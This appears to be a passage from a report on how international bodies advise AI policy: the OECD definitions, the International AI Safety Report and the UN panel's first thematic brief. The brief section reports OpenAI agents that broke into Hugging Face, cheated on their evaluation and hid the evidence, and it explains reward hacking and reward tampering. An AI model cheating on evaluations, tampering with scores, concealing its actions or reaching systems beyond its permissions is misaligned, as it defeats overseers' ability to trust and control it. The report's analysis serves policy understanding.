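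Each jurisdiction must still decide borderline cases under the shared wording. The EU's definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and four days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret it, according to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025). The definition also does not distinguish systems by how dangerous they are, so it covers both a chess program and the most capable chatbot. The OECD expects that lawmakers may need extra criteria to narrow the term.

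The gap is bigger for frontier AI, because the strictest duties apply to models. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment around an AI system. By 2024 it called a model a core component that the system uses to produce outputs, and Sun and colleagues count five senses of the word in that year's explanatory memorandum. The OECD could tolerate this inconsistency because it never meant to settle liability. The EU needs a clearer boundary between models and systems because the AI Act gives their providers different duties.

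Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and the network's architecture, and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning would then change the model, while a new content filter would change only the system. They cite a Chinese court case about AlienChat, a chatbot app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers because the parts they had added around the underlying model had elicited the obscene output.

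California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" in language very close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Nearly the same words therefore refer to a whole product in the OECD definition and to one component of it in SB 53.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Governments backed the idea for the report at a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute.

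For the first full edition, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated representatives to an advisory panel. Bengio led a team of specialist writers. The panel and outside reviewers from universities, companies and civil society commented on the drafts, but the writers had the final say on the content. By contrast, governments must approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report avoids that kind of bargaining, but governments can more easily ignore a report they have not approved.

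The International AI Safety Report records disagreements among experts. The January 2025 edition, for example, says that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is more honest than averaging their views, although readers don't learn how many experts hold each one.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. How much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a political choice, and governments that disagree about it can still use the report's summary of the evidence.

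Official documents have cited the International AI Safety Report mainly to show that a risk is widely recognised. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, cited the interim version to support its list of risks. The first expert group convened by California's governor drew on the January 2025 edition to sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Neither citation proves that the report changed a rule, since both documents had other sources for the same risks.

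The third of those categories, systemic risks, also causes confusion because the AI Act uses the term differently. In the International AI Safety Report, systemic risks are broad effects on society, such as job losses or the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. A major cyberattack is a systemic risk under the Act, but the report would normally class it as malicious use.

### The UN's scientific panel

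The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is separate from the EU's Scientific Panel. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025, following a commitment governments made at a summit the year before. Experts applied through an open call, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

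No more than two members of the UN panel may share a nationality or institutional affiliation. Members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific role, according to *AI explained*, a page from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes this mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Panel released the report just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The same resolution set up both the Panel and the Dialogue, where governments discuss how to respond to the Panel's evidence.

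### The brief of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The brief relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research.

The Panel distinguishes two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and more capable systems usually make fewer such errors. The other kind is misalignment, in which the system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's warning that making such a system better at planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

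According to the Panel, the agents had a goal nobody had given them, to cheat on their evaluation and hide the evidence. METR had described the motive as mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. The two accounts are compatible, but the Panel draws a somewhat stronger conclusion about what the agents were trying to do.

The Panel traces goals like this to training. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. An agent asked to repair a program, for instance, might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself, for example by editing the test results.

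Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, that all three were present in the summer of 2026. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layered safeguards, as options for governments.

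The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the Panel treats the attack as a warning of how control could be lost. The definition serves a different purpose from those in SB 53 and the American guidance on control incidents. It would be a poor trigger for incident reports, because a company should report trouble long before it can no longer stop its system.

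### How governments responded

Guterres supported the brief on the day it came out and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the Panel. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

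The brief is unlikely to have prompted the declaration, since 22 governments rarely agree on a text within hours. Both were responses to the same incidents, and their organisers probably timed them for the General Assembly's busiest week.

The EU supports the initiative, but the United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway. An institution without the United States would struggle to verify anything about the leading models, because American companies build most of them. Its members would also have to agree on how to measure a capability threshold, which neither the EU nor California has yet managed.

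### Who is represented

The OECD's expert group of 2018 had delegations from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, but none from China, India or any African country. Its work still reached some of these countries. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the text of the Recommendation. China and India could accept or reject these principles, which others had drafted.

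The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel draw on a wider range of countries than the OECD. China, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that nominated advisers for the first full edition of the report, and the UN's limit of two members per nationality stops any country from dominating the panel.

Some critics think including more nationalities doesn't solve the problem. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, disputes the Panel's description of its mandate as non-political, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions. The Panel noted in its preliminary report that a few companies in a few countries control most of the computing power, data and talent, but it also favoured spreading AI quickly to poorer countries. McNeil argues that this would make those countries more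 dependent on the same companies. The Panel could answer that it leaves the choice to governments, but a government that reads mostly about the benefits of adopting AI will probably give less thought to the alternatives.

Bengio has worked on the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, and has also had a part in the EU's Scientific Panel and Code of Practice and in California's first expert report. He is one of the most qualified people in the field, and his presence helps these groups learn from each other. But because he has been involved in all of them, a legislator shouldn't count each document as independent confirmation when they agree about a risk such as loss of control.

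### Whether the advice comes too late

The OECD's definition took almost seven years to get from the expert group to binding EU law. The UN panel was much faster, publishing its brief about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But by then the European Commission had already sent its first information requests to AI companies, and Governor Newsom had ordered new advice for California three days before the brief came out. The International AI Safety Report has tried to reduce such delays by publishing shorter updates between full editions, starting in October 2025.

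Publishing quickly matters less for a definition than for a warning. The 2023 revision was useful to the EU because it arrived while negotiators were still settling the Act and they could copy it into Article 3 with few changes. The UN brief has no comparable text for legislators to copy. A government persuaded by its section on aviation would still have to decide which AI incidents companies must report, to whom and how quickly.

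None of the three bodies has produced a common definition of a frontier model, and the EU and California still use different compute thresholds. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*, a repost of the Panel's announcement, and by then California's legislators will have had five months to introduce bills.
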